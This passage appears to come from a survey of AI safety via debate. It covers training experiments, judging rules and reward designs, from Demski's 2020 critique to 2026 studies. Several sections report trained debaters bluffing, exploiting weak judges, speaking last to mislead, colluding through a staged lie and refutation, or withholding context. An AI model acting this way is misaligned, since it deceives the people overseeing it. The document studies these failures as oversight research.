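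Wells and colleagues blamed two features of the rules. The critic gained only when the judge rejected the solution, even if the solution was correct, and the critic spoke last. They suggested penalizing a critic when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They had not yet tested either change.

These are early results from one training run per method, and the researchers had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison. Still, the results show that answers can improve while the judge learns less from each debate. Checking only the accuracy of the answers would not have revealed the critic's behavior.

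### Simulating training by choosing from many drafts

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to predict their effects without training anything. For each question, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. A weaker model judged the resulting debates. The researchers could then work out which solution would win if each side picked the best of several drafts.

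If there are N drafts and a debater picks the best of n random draws, the chance of ending up with the draft ranked r (where N is the best) is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The most persuasive of 50 drafts has a 2% chance of being drawn in one draw and an 18% chance in ten. The researchers could increase the pressure on the proposer and the critic separately by changing n, the number of draws. The drafts cost about $500 per question, and the main experiments covered only 28 questions, on programming, ARC-AGI puzzles and formal proofs.

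On the programming problems, choosing the proposals that most impressed the judge raised the proposer's win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop. Letting the proposer reply improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Putting more pressure on the critic made almost no difference overall, so most of the benefit came from having a critic at all. A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary criticisms helped a lot, while picking out the most damaging one usually added little.

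#### A persuasive counterexample with the wrong number

A stronger critic helped on programming problems where it could find a specific input on which the program failed. One program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. In a weak criticism, the critic tried several small networks, concluded that the formula matched each time, and insisted that it must be wrong anyway. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In the strongest criticism, the critic said that the answer for a network with a center and two endpoints should be 4, while the formula gave 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

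The criticism was right that the formula fails on this network, but it miscalculated the answer, which is 5. The first two steps go to one endpoint and back to the center. From there, each attempt has an even chance of reaching the other endpoint, and a failed attempt takes two steps, so reaching it takes three more steps on average. The critic won with a miscalculation that happened to support a true conclusion. Choosing criticisms by their effect on the judge can't distinguish such a miscalculation from a correct calculation, and a similar mistake could just as easily persuade the judge to reject a program that works.

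In another problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find an input that broke a faulty program. It presented a "concrete failing case", worked through it, and admitted that the program handled it correctly. More pressure on the critic lowered accuracy on this problem.

Part of this may be an artifact of the experiment. To save money, the researchers turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics did their thinking in front of the judge. A critic might name several supposed flaws and withdraw them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had little reason to believe the critic. The critics in DeepMind's study could discard their failed attempts privately.

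### Why the results differ

| Study | Debaters | Judge | Accuracy | Change in the arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, trained | GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts | Judge improves by 4 points | More quotations; little useful rebuttal |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash class, trained | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Alice peaks 2 points higher than with the judge alone, and stays there | Real flaws, quibbles and bluffs |
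| Wells and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | Proposer improves; judge gets worse | Blanket condemnation; late reversals |
| Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6, selected drafts | Weaker open models | Proposer improves with a critic | More counterexamples on some problems |

Debaters learned to quote a story when doing so could increase their reward. In the mathematics studies, the judge had the whole problem, so critics had no hidden evidence to reveal. They could win only by finding a mistake or convincing the judge that there was one.

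The DeepMind study and the one by Wells and colleagues agree more than their main results suggest. In both, the critic learned to mislead the judge when it was allowed to write enough. Wells and colleagues' critic could write several hundred words per turn, while DeepMind's was limited to 150. This limit is probably the most important difference between the studies, because DeepMind's critic also dominated the debate when the limit was removed. Speaking last can't explain the different results alone, since DeepMind's critic also spoke last in the main experiment.

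Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems in their study. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues capped the length of the model's reasoning, which left it room to improve. The stronger judge in that study was almost perfect at the start, so its verdicts could get much worse but only slightly better.

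The judges also had different tasks. DeepMind's judge was supposed to decide only whether the final answer was correct. Wells and colleagues had their judge assess whether the solution was valid, and they were unsure they had defined the judge's options well. A critic who complains that a solution isn't a full proof is more likely to persuade the second judge, because an incomplete argument can still end in the right answer. Wells and colleagues' critic may have exploited an unclear judging criterion as well as a weak judge.

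The studies disagree about whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's early experiments, a critic that stayed fixed while Alice trained was no better than no critic. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, an ordinary critic was enough. Its critic may have had an easier task, because Arcadia Alignment's method selects among drafts for one question, which can't produce a trick that works on every question, like Alice's imitation of the judge. Over thousands of training steps, Alice could learn what a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment plans to test this explanation by comparing its method with full training runs.

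## Judging by truth: why an honest verdict may teach debaters little

Critics learned to bluff in training partly because their judges were weak. A better judge would be harder to fool. But in July 2020 the researcher Abram Demski argued that a judge who simply picks the answer most likely to be true gives debaters poor feedback, even if flaws are easier to point out than to hide.

Demski wanted three things from a judging rule. It should make truth-telling an equilibrium. It should also give debaters useful feedback before they reach that equilibrium, since otherwise they may never reach it. And people should be able to follow the rule both early in training, when the debaters are bad, and late, when they are good.

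### What an honest judge leaves unrewarded

Suppose the judge is 80% confident in Bob's answer, and an excellent objection from Alice lowers this to 60%. Bob still wins, and Alice gets the same reward as if she had written nonsense. Judges of high-school debates are meant to set their own opinions aside, and Demski thought this made sense because judges who voted for what they honestly believed would usually fail to reward good arguments.

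Alice would get some credit here if her reward were based on the judge's probability, or on several votes (Kenton and colleagues used eight). But an argument that doesn't change the judge's belief still gets no credit, even if it is a necessary first step towards a better argument.

Lies have a similar problem, because a debater caught in a lie may still be defending the right answer. Early in training, a debater with the right answer might say something false in 80% of debates, and one with the wrong answer in 90%. If the judge initially thinks Alice's answer is 50% likely to be right and then catches her in a falsehood, that probability falls only to 47%, or 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9). If the two rates were 1% and 50%, it would fall to 2%. An honest judge therefore punishes lies heavily only when debaters with the right answer have mostly stopped telling them.

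### Adding eight numbers

Demski's main example is a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. Suppose the list is 7, 12, 5, 9, 3, 14, 8, 6. The total is 64, which takes seven additions to work out, but the judge has time for only three. Alice says 64 and Bob says 65. As in the prime-counting game, Bob is meant to split his total into halves, and Alice says which half is wrong:

| Bob's claim | What the judge adds | Alice's reply |
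|---|---|---|
| The halves are 33 and 32 | 33 + 32 = 65 | The second half isn't 32 |
| The pairs in the second half are 17 and 15 | 17 + 15 = 32 | The last pair isn't 15 |
| The last pair, 8 and 6, makes 15 | 8 + 6 = 14 | None needed |

But an honest judge has to decide whether the total is 64 or 65, not whether Bob made a mistake. The judge has confirmed only that the last pair makes 14. If the first half were 34, the total would be 65, and Bob would be right despite his mistake. Both debaters accepted 33 for the first half, but early in training their agreement gives the judge little reason to trust that figure.

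The incentive to split disappears before any of this happens. Suppose Alice has said 64 and is deciding whether to add that the halves are 33 and 31. The judge can check that these add up to 64, but halves of 33 and 32 would support an answer of 65 equally well, so a distrustful judge stays at 50%. Alice has gained nothing and has given Bob two more claims to attack. Splitting would help her only if the judge believed that Bob would have exposed a false half, and Bob has not yet learned to do that.

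Late in training, the judge may have the opposite problem. If Alice answers first, she can choose the right answer, and if Bob has to give a different one, his will be wrong. If the judge has learned that the first speaker is right 99% of the time, Alice can gain at most one percentage point by splitting her total, so she has little reason to do it.

She could also say 65, and the judge would probably accept it. Bob could use all three additions to prove that the second half adds up to 31, but then he could not prove the first half's total. His objection alone is weak evidence because he would also have objected to 64. In a dialogue Demski wrote to illustrate this, the first debater refuses to justify its total, calls its opponent a shady character and wins. Honest play is unstable because the judge checks first speakers less closely as they become more honest.

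Demski allowed that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but he had not seen an argument that one would.

People may favor the first speaker even without a good reason. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes an experiment with human judges in which speaking first had no connection with being right. In debates where the researchers had not tried to bias the judge, judges were right 75% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker about 70% of the time in either case. These figures come from only 72 judgments, but the gap was still large across all 369 (63% compared with 41%).

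### Two stricter rules

Since the honest judge doesn't reliably punish false statements, Demski considered borrowing a rule from high-school debate. Under this rule, any claim counts as true if nobody answers it, and a refutation succeeds unless somebody refutes it. Alice would then have a reason to split her total, because the judge would accept 33 and 31 unless Bob objected.

Demski called this a terrible rule because it rewards having the last word. A debater can save a false claim for the final turn, when nobody can answer it. The second-to-last turn has nearly the same problem, since a debater can use it for a claim that takes two turns to refute. He later suggested giving debates the same chance of ending after every turn, so that debaters could never know that a statement would go unanswered.

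Some early AI judges behaved as if they followed the last-word rule. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favored whichever side spoke last. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged debates among four teams and always chose one of the two that spoke in the second half, usually the team that spoke last. These are old models, but the critic that Wells and colleagues trained in 2026 also learned to save its attack for the end.

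Demski's other substitute was a rule that the first debater to say something false loses. A statement counts as false if the judge thinks it is wrong, perhaps after hearing the opponent's argument. If neither debater says anything false, the judge gives an honest verdict. Demski liked this rule at first because it seemed to train debaters to stay honest for longer and longer.

But it also rewards saying as little as possible. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of true statements. If Alice states only her total, she has a 2% chance of losing this way. If she also states two halves and two pairs, she makes five claims, and the chance rises to about 10%. The extra claims don't help her, because under this rule the judge doesn't assume that unanswered claims are true. A debater whom the judge already trusts therefore does best by stating only an answer.

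### Christiano: trust what the opponent could have challenged

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, replied that if a debate could have run for several more rounds and nobody challenged anything, the judge should assume that each debater could have used those rounds to defend every statement. If no time is left, he said, the judge should make a best guess.

With eight numbers, this restores the incentive to split. Suppose Alice says that 64 is the sum of 33 and 31, and two rounds remain. If Bob challenged 31, she could split it into 17 and 14. If he then challenged 14, the judge could check it by adding 8 and 6. So if Bob challenges nothing, the judge can accept her halves. If Bob says 65 without justifying it or challenging Alice, she wins. If he splits 65 into 33 and 32, she challenges the 32, and he can't defend it.

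Under Christiano's rule, unlike the high-school one, a judge who hears "X because of Y and Z" in the final turn, with no time left, should reject it unless Y, Z and the step to X are all obvious. A debater who says "I don't know, but I suspect X" then has a better answer than one who claims to be certain. Christiano thought this would also stop circular arguments, because a judge who is uncertain about the claims at the bottom of an argument will be uncertain about everything built on them.

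He agreed that the judge's assumption would be wrong early in training. He expected it to become more accurate as debaters learned to challenge false claims, which would force their opponents to justify their answers honestly. Even then, the judge could infer from silence only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. Christiano called it an open research question how much a judge can conclude when both answers seem defensible.

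Christiano also explained that if debate works and the judge knows it does, the debater who wins under his rule will be the one the judge honestly believes. But this agreement results from debate working, so it can't explain why debaters would learn to argue well.

OpenAI's experiments show why it is difficult to infer much from a debater's silence. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes rules under which a disputed sub-claim gets its own debate, and whoever wins that debate wins the whole game. The judges assumed that an objection was probably valid if the debater it targeted had conceded it, but the researchers were fairly sure that this assumption was wrong.

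Suppose Bob has a 10% chance of winning and raises an objection that has a 15% chance of succeeding. Alice would win 85% of the time if she fought it and 88% of the time if she conceded it, so she should concede. The judge would then treat the objection as probably valid, although it had an 85% chance of failing.

Barnes and colleagues also told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. They reasoned that if complete honesty beats every dishonest strategy, the best debaters will be honest, and it doesn't matter how the judge treats two liars. But training may start with two liars. The researchers worried that if the judge doesn't reliably prefer the less dishonest one, debaters may have no way to become honest gradually. This problem is close to Demski's complaint about the honest judge, and Christiano's rule doesn't remove it.

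### Kosoy: keep the honest verdict and fix the answers

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, thought the judge should give an honest opinion and that other parts of the method should change. In Kosoy's version, the question has a yes-or-no answer, and one debater always argues for yes and the other for no. Because the first speaker can't choose which answer to defend, the judge has no reason to trust a debater for speaking first.

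Kosoy also proposed using other data to supply the missing early feedback. Developers could first train the debaters on human debates, or have them learn to predict human behavior in general, which includes judges' verdicts.

Language models have made this part of the reply stronger. They learn from huge amounts of human writing before they debate, so they don't have to learn to argue from wins and losses alone. In DeepMind's mathematics experiment, votes on whether Alice's answer was correct were enough to improve her accuracy. This result is evidence against the broadest version of Demski's worry about early training, but it provides little evidence about the late stage, when a judge may trust a good debater too much.

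Kosoy and Demski also had different ambitions for debate. Demski asked whether it could settle questions whose full justification is too large to show anyone, as with a very long list of numbers. Kosoy doubted that arguments could always be broken down so that the judge needs to see only part of them, but thought debate would still be useful because an AI system could find answers that people can fully understand much faster than people could. The opponent would then protect the judge from misleading arguments, and the judge would not have to accept claims about parts of an argument that the debate never reached.

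Demski said that the fixed answers in Kosoy's version greatly reduced his objections. But he pointed out that it no longer makes sense to speak of a truth-telling equilibrium when the answers are fixed. Success would depend instead on whether opponents usually expose false claims, given enough time. With assigned sides, judging by an honest verdict also rewards the same arguments as judging by persuasiveness, so this version keeps the problems of rewarding persuasion. Many useful answers are also neither yes nor no. If the right answer is "it depends", the debaters may spend their time arguing about what the question means.

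For open-ended questions, Kosoy suggested rewarding each debater with the judge's probability for its own answer minus the judge's probability for its opponent's. If the judge gives Alice's answer 70% and Bob's 40%, Alice gets 0.3 and Bob gets −0.3. The probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, because both answers could be right. If both debaters give the same answer, both get zero, so neither has a reason to look for flaws in it.

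### Shah: remove the first speaker

Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, suggested making the roles symmetrical, as OpenAI's rules already did. The debaters answer at the same time, and each makes a case and attacks the other's, so the judge has no first speaker to trust.

Irving and colleagues listed this among several remedies in 2018. They also considered playing each debate twice with the order swapped, which doubles the judge's reading, and giving one side a head start, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 points.

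Demski replied that symmetry creates a new problem. The debaters are usually copies of one model, so they may often give the same answer, which leaves the judge with nothing to decide. This may happen early in training, before the answer is any good. Forcing them to disagree would not help much, because if both have to move away from the best answer, both will probably be wrong.

Shah proposed discarding debates in which both debaters give the same answer and trying again. If debaters agree 95% of the time, it takes 20 attempts on average to find a disagreement. Developers could instead make disagreements more common and correct for this when calculating the rewards, a technique called importance sampling. Or they could reward variety at first and gradually remove that reward. Demski accepted that some version of this would probably work, so he dropped his objection to symmetrical roles.

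He had also considered hiding from the judge which debater answered first. But the first debater might prove that the second had seen its answer before choosing a different one, especially if the debaters could inspect each other's internal workings. Scott Garrabrant, another researcher, suggested having the two debaters answer unrelated questions, so that their answers could never match. Demski thought this solved the problem completely. Shah didn't think it would make debate less safe, because the debaters would still look for flaws in each other's arguments. But he thought answers to the same question were easier to compare.

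### Must a debater answer the opponent's argument?

Demski and Shah returned to the last-word problem in the comments on Demski's later essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Demski proposed scoring each reply separately. Debaters would lose more points for being refuted than they would gain for refuting their opponent, so that a beaten debater would concede instead of trying to get the last word. Shah argued that the ordinary zero-sum game could already make honesty the best strategy.

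His proof assumes that every right answer has a finite tree of sub-claims beneath it. The judge can check the claims at the bottom and whether each set of sub-claims supports the claim above. An honest first debater states the answer and the sub-claims directly beneath it. The opponent must either concede or dispute one of the sub-claims, and a dispute moves the debate one level down. Since the tree is finite, the debate ends at the latest when it reaches a claim the judge can check, and the honest debater wins. If both debaters move at the same time, an honest debater wins at least half the time, which is the most any strategy can guarantee in a symmetric zero-sum game.

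Demski objected to the step in which the opponent has to dispute a sub-claim. Suppose Alice says that 2 + 2 = 4, because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3, and 1 + 3 = 4. Bob says the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When Alice asks which of her steps is wrong, Bob says he doesn't know, but that his own argument shows one of them must be. If she disputes 2 + 3 = 6, he can say it follows from 2 + 4 = 7, and so on. Each step is consistent with the one before, so the debate never reaches a claim that exposes the error.

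Demski accepted Shah's proof for games in which the debate must examine Alice's claims, and for truly endless debates in which debaters must answer each other's questions. Shah said he hadn't realized that Demski was considering a game without such a requirement. If debaters avoided each other's arguments, he suggested, the judge could follow both lines of argument, which would take twice the work. Shah also acknowledged that a debate of limited length needs the stronger assumption that every right answer has an argument tree shallow enough to fit, and that this assumption is presumably false.

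Demski also conceded that his special scoring helped only under odd assumptions that made debate look hopeless anyway. If every honest argument has a convincing dishonest reply, the game gives sufficiently clever debaters no way to tell which arguments are honest. He still hoped that honest refutations would be easier to find during training. Shah also withdrew his initial claim that Demski's assumptions imply that right answers have checkable trees.

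A larger disagreement remained between Demski and Christiano. Demski came to think that researchers could meet all his concerns by giving up on using debate for arguments too large to show a judge. Christiano replied that he mostly cared about this ambitious use. He didn't accept Demski's remaining objections to it, which were about circular arguments and arguments too deep for a debate to search.

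### Requiring debaters to split their claims

Later theorists made splitting a rule of the game instead of hoping that the verdict would encourage it. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the judge's payoffs lead debaters towards correct answers on problems that divide into stable enough parts. But the proof shows only that Bob has some winning reply to each dishonest strategy Alice might use, and that reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways.

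In the 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob must choose one of Alice's pieces to continue with unless he shows that her split is too fragile. He has one method for choosing that works against every dishonest Alice. This requirement to choose answers Demski's 2 + 2 objection, because Bob can't change the subject to an argument of his own. The protocol also helps with early training, since honest play doesn't depend on a skilled or honest opponent.

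The guarantee covers debaters who follow the honest strategy fully, so it doesn't ensure that a slightly less dishonest debater does slightly better. It may also take many debates to catch a lie. If Bob knew that 65 was wrong but not where the mistake was, he could choose a half at random, then a pair, then a number. With one mistake among eight places, he would find it one time in eight, and a fourth level of splitting would reduce that to one time in sixteen. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on the problems they study if it treats human judgments as a black box, meaning that it can request them but has no information about how people reach them.

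A correct verdict also settles only the question the judge was asked. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate with a correct verdict and only accurate statements may still convey other information that nobody has controlled. Suppose Bob truthfully mentions an old oil stain under the used car. The buyer correctly decides not to buy it, but now also wrongly believes that its new engine leaks. An honest verdict rewards Bob for the decision regardless of the false belief.

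## Judging by insight: rewarding the debater who teaches the judge more

If a buyer comes to believe wrongly that the engine leaks, they understand the car less well than before, even if they are right not to buy it. Under an insight criterion, this would count against Bob.

Under this criterion, a debater could gain by saying things that would lose an ordinary debate. Alice could mention the crash that only she knows about, and either debater could point out the security flaw that both programs share. A debater who sees that the opponent is right could say so and explain why.

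*debate experiments at the curve lessonline and manifest*, a post by an organizer of live debates, suggests that human debaters also don't admit where they are wrong, because they have to focus on how they look to the audience. The organizer looked for ways to protect the debaters' status, but developers of AI debaters can change the reward instead.

To reward insight, developers have to express it as a number. They could ask the judge for a rating, measure how far the judge's belief moved or how much closer it came to a known answer, or give the judge an exam. Researchers tested in 2026 whether judges' learning carried over to related questions, but no published experiment seems to have compared persuasion with insight while keeping everything else the same. The arguments for and against each version of the reward therefore rest mostly on theory.

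### Asking the judge

In the simplest version, the judge reports how much each debater taught them. This works on any question, including those nobody can answer, and it can reward things that are hard to test, such as a helpful way of looking at a problem. But a judge can feel they learned a lot without having learned anything true.

Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021) made a case for AI debate, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, responded with a thought experiment. An AI system writes sentences, and a person rates each from 1 to 100 for how good, valuable and useful it seems. Yudkowsky assumed that the system cares only about the rating of its current sentence and can't seize control of the ratings. He still expected it to learn to "break the operator".

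He thinks people can tell good arguments from bad ones about as well as they needed to when only other people were trying to persuade them. A system that searches much harder than any person for highly rated sentences will find some that exploit weaknesses no human persuader has found.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with some statistics. Suppose a rating U is the sentence's true value V plus an error D, and that V and D are independent, average zero and follow bell curves. The expected true value of a sentence with rating u is then

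u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(D)).

If the sentences' true values and the rater's errors both have a variance of 1, a sentence rated 3 has an expected value of 1.5. If the errors have a variance of 10, even a sentence rated 11 has an expected value of only 1, though that is still above average. High ratings are even less reliable when the rater makes larger errors about some kinds of sentence, because a search for high ratings will concentrate on those kinds. Early search engines could find omelet recipes by looking for pages that often used the word "omelet", but this stopped working once spammers filled their pages with it.

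Ngo agreed and saw the argument as a reason to use debate, which might let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. Ngo expected debate to fail at some point too, but hoped it would first help researchers find a better way to align AI systems. Ngo had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified.

The commenter William_S suggested having the judge check each step of an argument without seeing the other steps, as one can with a mathematical proof. This might protect a verdict, but it wouldn't help much with rating insight, because a judge who sees only one step can't say how much the whole explanation taught them.

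Yudkowsky's objection also applies to judging by persuasiveness, and the judge hacking that researchers have seen in training is a mild example of the problem. But developers can sometimes check a verdict against the facts later, while they have to test the judge to find out whether the judge really learned something.

### Paying for changes of mind

Another option is to ignore how the judge feels and reward debaters for changing the judge's belief. Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* considers an expert whose evidence you can verify but who may show you only part of it. It suggests paying the expert every time you change your mind within a set period. An expert who stopped while you were still wrong would miss a payment, because the remaining evidence would change your mind again.

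Suppose one AI knows all five facts about the used car and is rewarded each time the buyer changes their mind about whether it is a good buy. It could reveal the low price, the rust, the new engine, the crash and the worn brakes, in that order. The buyer's log-odds would go from 0 to +1, −1, +2, 0 and then −2. The buyer would change their mind three times and end with the right answer.

This works only if the AI has time to reveal everything. Suppose it can state only one fact and is rewarded more for changing the buyer's estimate more. Mentioning the engine would move the buyer from 50% to 89%, a change of 39 points. Mentioning a defect would move the buyer from 50% to 20%, which is correct, but the AI will mention the engine because the defect changes the estimate by only 30 points.

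Moving the judge from 50% to 80% earns the same reward as moving the judge from 50% to 20%, whichever answer is right, so a misleading surprise is rewarded as much as a true one. The total reward also depends on the order of the facts. The order above moves the buyer by 157 points. Listing the three defects first, then the engine and the price, moves the buyer by only 67, although the buyer learns the same five facts. Paul Christiano rejected Grace's proposal on the related ground that the expert would get the largest reward by splitting the information into tiny pieces.

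Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) added a second AI to deal with lies. The second AI predicts what the judge will believe at the end of the process. The first AI then gives an argument and gets a larger reward the further the prediction moves. The two repeat these steps until the prediction settles.

Suppose a lie would raise the judge's confidence in a claim from 50% to 90%, but a later argument would expose the lie and bring the judge back to 50%. An inexperienced forecaster follows the judge up to 90% and back, so both the lie and its exposure earn a reward. An experienced forecaster expects the exposure and stays at 50%, so the lie earns no reward.

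Hubinger required the arguing AI to care only about the reward for its current argument, so that it wouldn't hand out information in small pieces. He thought this short-sightedness would make AI systems safer anyway. Developers would have to check that the AI really was short-sighted, and he hoped the forecaster could help with that.

A settled forecast means only that no further argument is likely to change the judge's mind. One commenter objected that the judge could still be wrong. A stubbornly prejudiced judge, for example, would settle quickly. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) nevertheless proposes market making for groups of language models as an alternative to a contest of persuasion.

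### Paying for accuracy

Developers who know the correct answer can reward movement towards it. With a log score, a speech earns

log₂ (probability of the correct answer after the speech / probability before it).

A debater earns 1 bit for doubling the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer. Raising that probability from 50% to 80% earns 0.68 bits, and lowering it from 50% to 20% loses 1.32 bits. The score doesn't depend on which answer the debater was supposed to defend.

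In the car debate where only Alice knew about the crash, the buyer ended up 50% confident that the car was a good buy. If Alice discloses the crash, the buyer becomes 80% confident that it is a bad buy. Alice then gains 0.68 bits if the car is a bad buy and loses 1.32 bits if it is a good one. Since there is a 20% chance that it is a good one, she gains 0.28 bits on average.

Rewarding accuracy can also give debaters a reason to leave out relevant facts. In the one-fact car debate, the rust alone brings the buyer's estimate to the correct 20%. Once Alice has mentioned it, Bob should say something irrelevant, since any other relevant fact would make the estimate less accurate.

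Since the log score needs an answer key, developers could use it only on questions whose answers they can check. They would then have to hope that debaters keep disclosing unfavorable facts on other questions, which is untested.

### Who gets credit for a refutation

A refutation teaches the judge something only because someone made a false claim. Suppose Alice tells a lie that lowers the judge's belief in the correct answer from 50% to 20%, and Bob's refutation then raises it to 80%. The judge would also have reached 80% if Alice had not lied and Bob had explained the answer directly.

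| Reward | Bob explains directly | Alice's lie | Bob's refutation | Lie and refutation together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change in belief | 30 points | 30 points | 60 points | 90 points |
| Log score, ignoring losses | 0.68 bits | 0 | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Full log score | 0.68 bits | −1.32 bits | 2.00 bits | 0.68 bits |

With either of the first two rewards, the pair earns about three times as much by confusing the judge with a lie and then correcting it. Two copies of one model could take turns telling the lie. Judges' ratings could also reward this behavior if a dramatic correction feels more instructive than an explanation that prevents the mistake.

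The full log score removes the joint gain, because the debaters' rewards add up to the judge's overall improvement. But Bob still does better if Alice misleads the judge first, so he has a reason to let a misunderstanding grow before he corrects it. A zero-sum reward would also prevent a joint gain, but each debater could then benefit from spoiling the other's explanation.

Without an answer key, the judge has to estimate how much each debater helped, and when it does so matters. Suppose a judge thinks a company has a 10% chance of going bankrupt. News of a large loss raises this to 40%, but learning that much of the loss was a one-off charge lowers it to 20%. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) uses these percentages to show why an AI might leave out context.

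A judge who has heard only about the loss sees a 40% chance that the news raised their log score by 2 bits and a 60% chance that it lowered the score by 0.58, so they would value the news at 0.45 bits. If they heard the explanation too, they would value the two together at only 0.06 bits. An AI would therefore get more immediate credit by leaving out the explanation.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest waiting until nobody has anything to add, and then valuing each contribution using everything the judge has heard. Under the judge's final belief of 20%, the news of the loss made the judge's expected score 0.07 bits worse, and the explanation made it 0.13 bits better. A second AI would therefore gain by supplying the explanation if the first left it out, so the first does better to include it from the start. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that in equilibrium the first AI gives information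 that nobody can gain by adding to, and the others stay silent.

This arrangement isn't zero-sum, so if only two AIs take part, they can leave out the explanation and together earn 0.45 bits instead of 0.06. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would therefore let as many AIs join as necessary, since another AI could earn a reward by exposing the omission.

They acknowledge another problem that adding participants doesn't solve. A true and useful point may have a misleading rebuttal that is easy to make but very hard to answer, perhaps because the answer takes a long explanation. The first AI then won't make the point, because somebody would rebut it and the AI would lose more by defending it than it gained by making it.

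### Setting an exam

In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) wanted to test more than one of a person's beliefs. His proposal was for a single AI teaching a person, not for a debate. He worried that an AI could mislead people with true statements, for example by saying that a plan will reduce cancer without mentioning that it will kill everyone. A person who understood the plan could also answer other questions about it, such as whether anyone would survive.

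If the exam were short, the AI could have the person memorize the answers. Armstrong therefore suggested picking one question at random from an enormous list for the person to answer after the lesson. The AI gets its reward if the answer is right. Because any of the questions could come up, the AI has to teach something that helps with as many of them as possible.

Many of the questions would be incomprehensible, because they would refer to technical details of the AI's model of the world. A second AI therefore puts the chosen question into plain language. The full procedure is designed to keep this translator from giving away the answer:

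1. Both AIs start with the same information.
2. Developers choose yes-or-no questions for which, given that information, either answer is about equally likely. They include the opposite of every question, so a person who always says "no" will be right only half the time.
3. The first AI receives new evidence and teaches the person what follows from it.
4. The second AI, which has seen neither the evidence nor the lesson, rephrases a random question.
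5. The person answers it alone.

To save time, Armstrong would hold the exam only occasionally and without warning.

A commenter pointed out that most of the questions might concern details that don't matter to people, so someone could do well on them and still miss the most important consequence of the new evidence. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem. Another commenter struggled to think of any subject where a computer could generate a huge list of questions that people can't understand at first but could understand after a translation.

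The person might also pass without understanding anything. The first AI could compress its evidence into a short code and have the person memorize it as a row of imaginary objects. The second could then translate a question about proteins into "is the third object a warm color?" Armstrong accepted that this could work if the person went along with it. But both AIs would have to use the same code, so developers might be able to disrupt the scheme. He also didn't know whether a memorized code would work better than something closer to understanding when there were a billion possible questions.

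The answer key can also be wrong, because it comes from the AI's own model. Armstrong assumed that getting an AI to report facts about its model is fairly easy, and that the hard part is making people understand them. An exam based on that model tests whether a person has learned what the AI believes, including any mistakes.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that exams could help detect stalling, manipulation, collusion and selective evidence in debates. In the bridge debate, Bob's true but irrelevant remark about a missing cable wouldn't help the judge answer questions about the supports. To divide the credit between the debaters, developers could give the same exam to judges who read the whole debate and to others who read it without Alice's speeches. They would need many exams, because one yes-or-no question is weak evidence about a debater. If one debater's judges get 70% right and another's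 get 60%, each debater needs about 180 exams for the difference to be twice its standard error.

### Answers that ignore the question

A judge who rewards useful information may reward information unrelated to the question. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* (2021), Joe Collman imagined a debate about what 2 + 2 is. Alice says 4. Bob describes something people could do right away to make a global catastrophe less likely, and argues convincingly that rewarding this answer would be best for the world. Collman expected Bob to win, even if the judge was told to pick the response that best answered the question.

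Collman's argument assumes a judge who wants to make whichever decision does the most good. Debaters who know far more than people will nearly always have something more valuable to say than an answer to the question. The most valuable thing they know will usually have nothing to do with the question, so if answers have a length limit, the best debaters will use all the space to tell the judge that instead. Collman was more than 99% confident that this was a problem with perfect debaters and this kind of judge, but much less sure about its practical effects. He expected real debaters to develop this behavior gradually, first by extending their answers and later by ignoring the question.

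One objection is that the judge could declare "4" the winner and still use Bob's advice. Collman replied that the decision also trains the debaters. Suppose the building is on fire and someone asks when to have lunch. One debater suggests one o'clock and the other points out the fire. A sensible judge would reward the warning so that the debaters keep giving such warnings.

Another commenter asked why a rational judge would choose an answer that ignores the question if that choice is bad. Collman replied it would sometimes be the right choice, and that this is part of the problem. If good debaters sometimes ignore the question, people will find it harder to notice when a debater has manipulated the judge into rewarding a useless or dangerous answer.

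Collman worried about judges who disregard their instructions. But a judge told to reward insight might reward Bob's advice while following instructions, because the advice could well count as what Irving and colleagues call "the most useful true thing".

Even debaters who start with the question may not stay with it. Each turn, a debater can either support its earlier claims or add a new one. Collman expected debaters to move on as soon as a new revelation would be worth more to the judge than more support for the last one. The judge would then hear many important claims with little evidence for any of them. This might be fine for ideas that people can test easily and safely, but the debaters might have no reason to check that a test is as safe as it looks.

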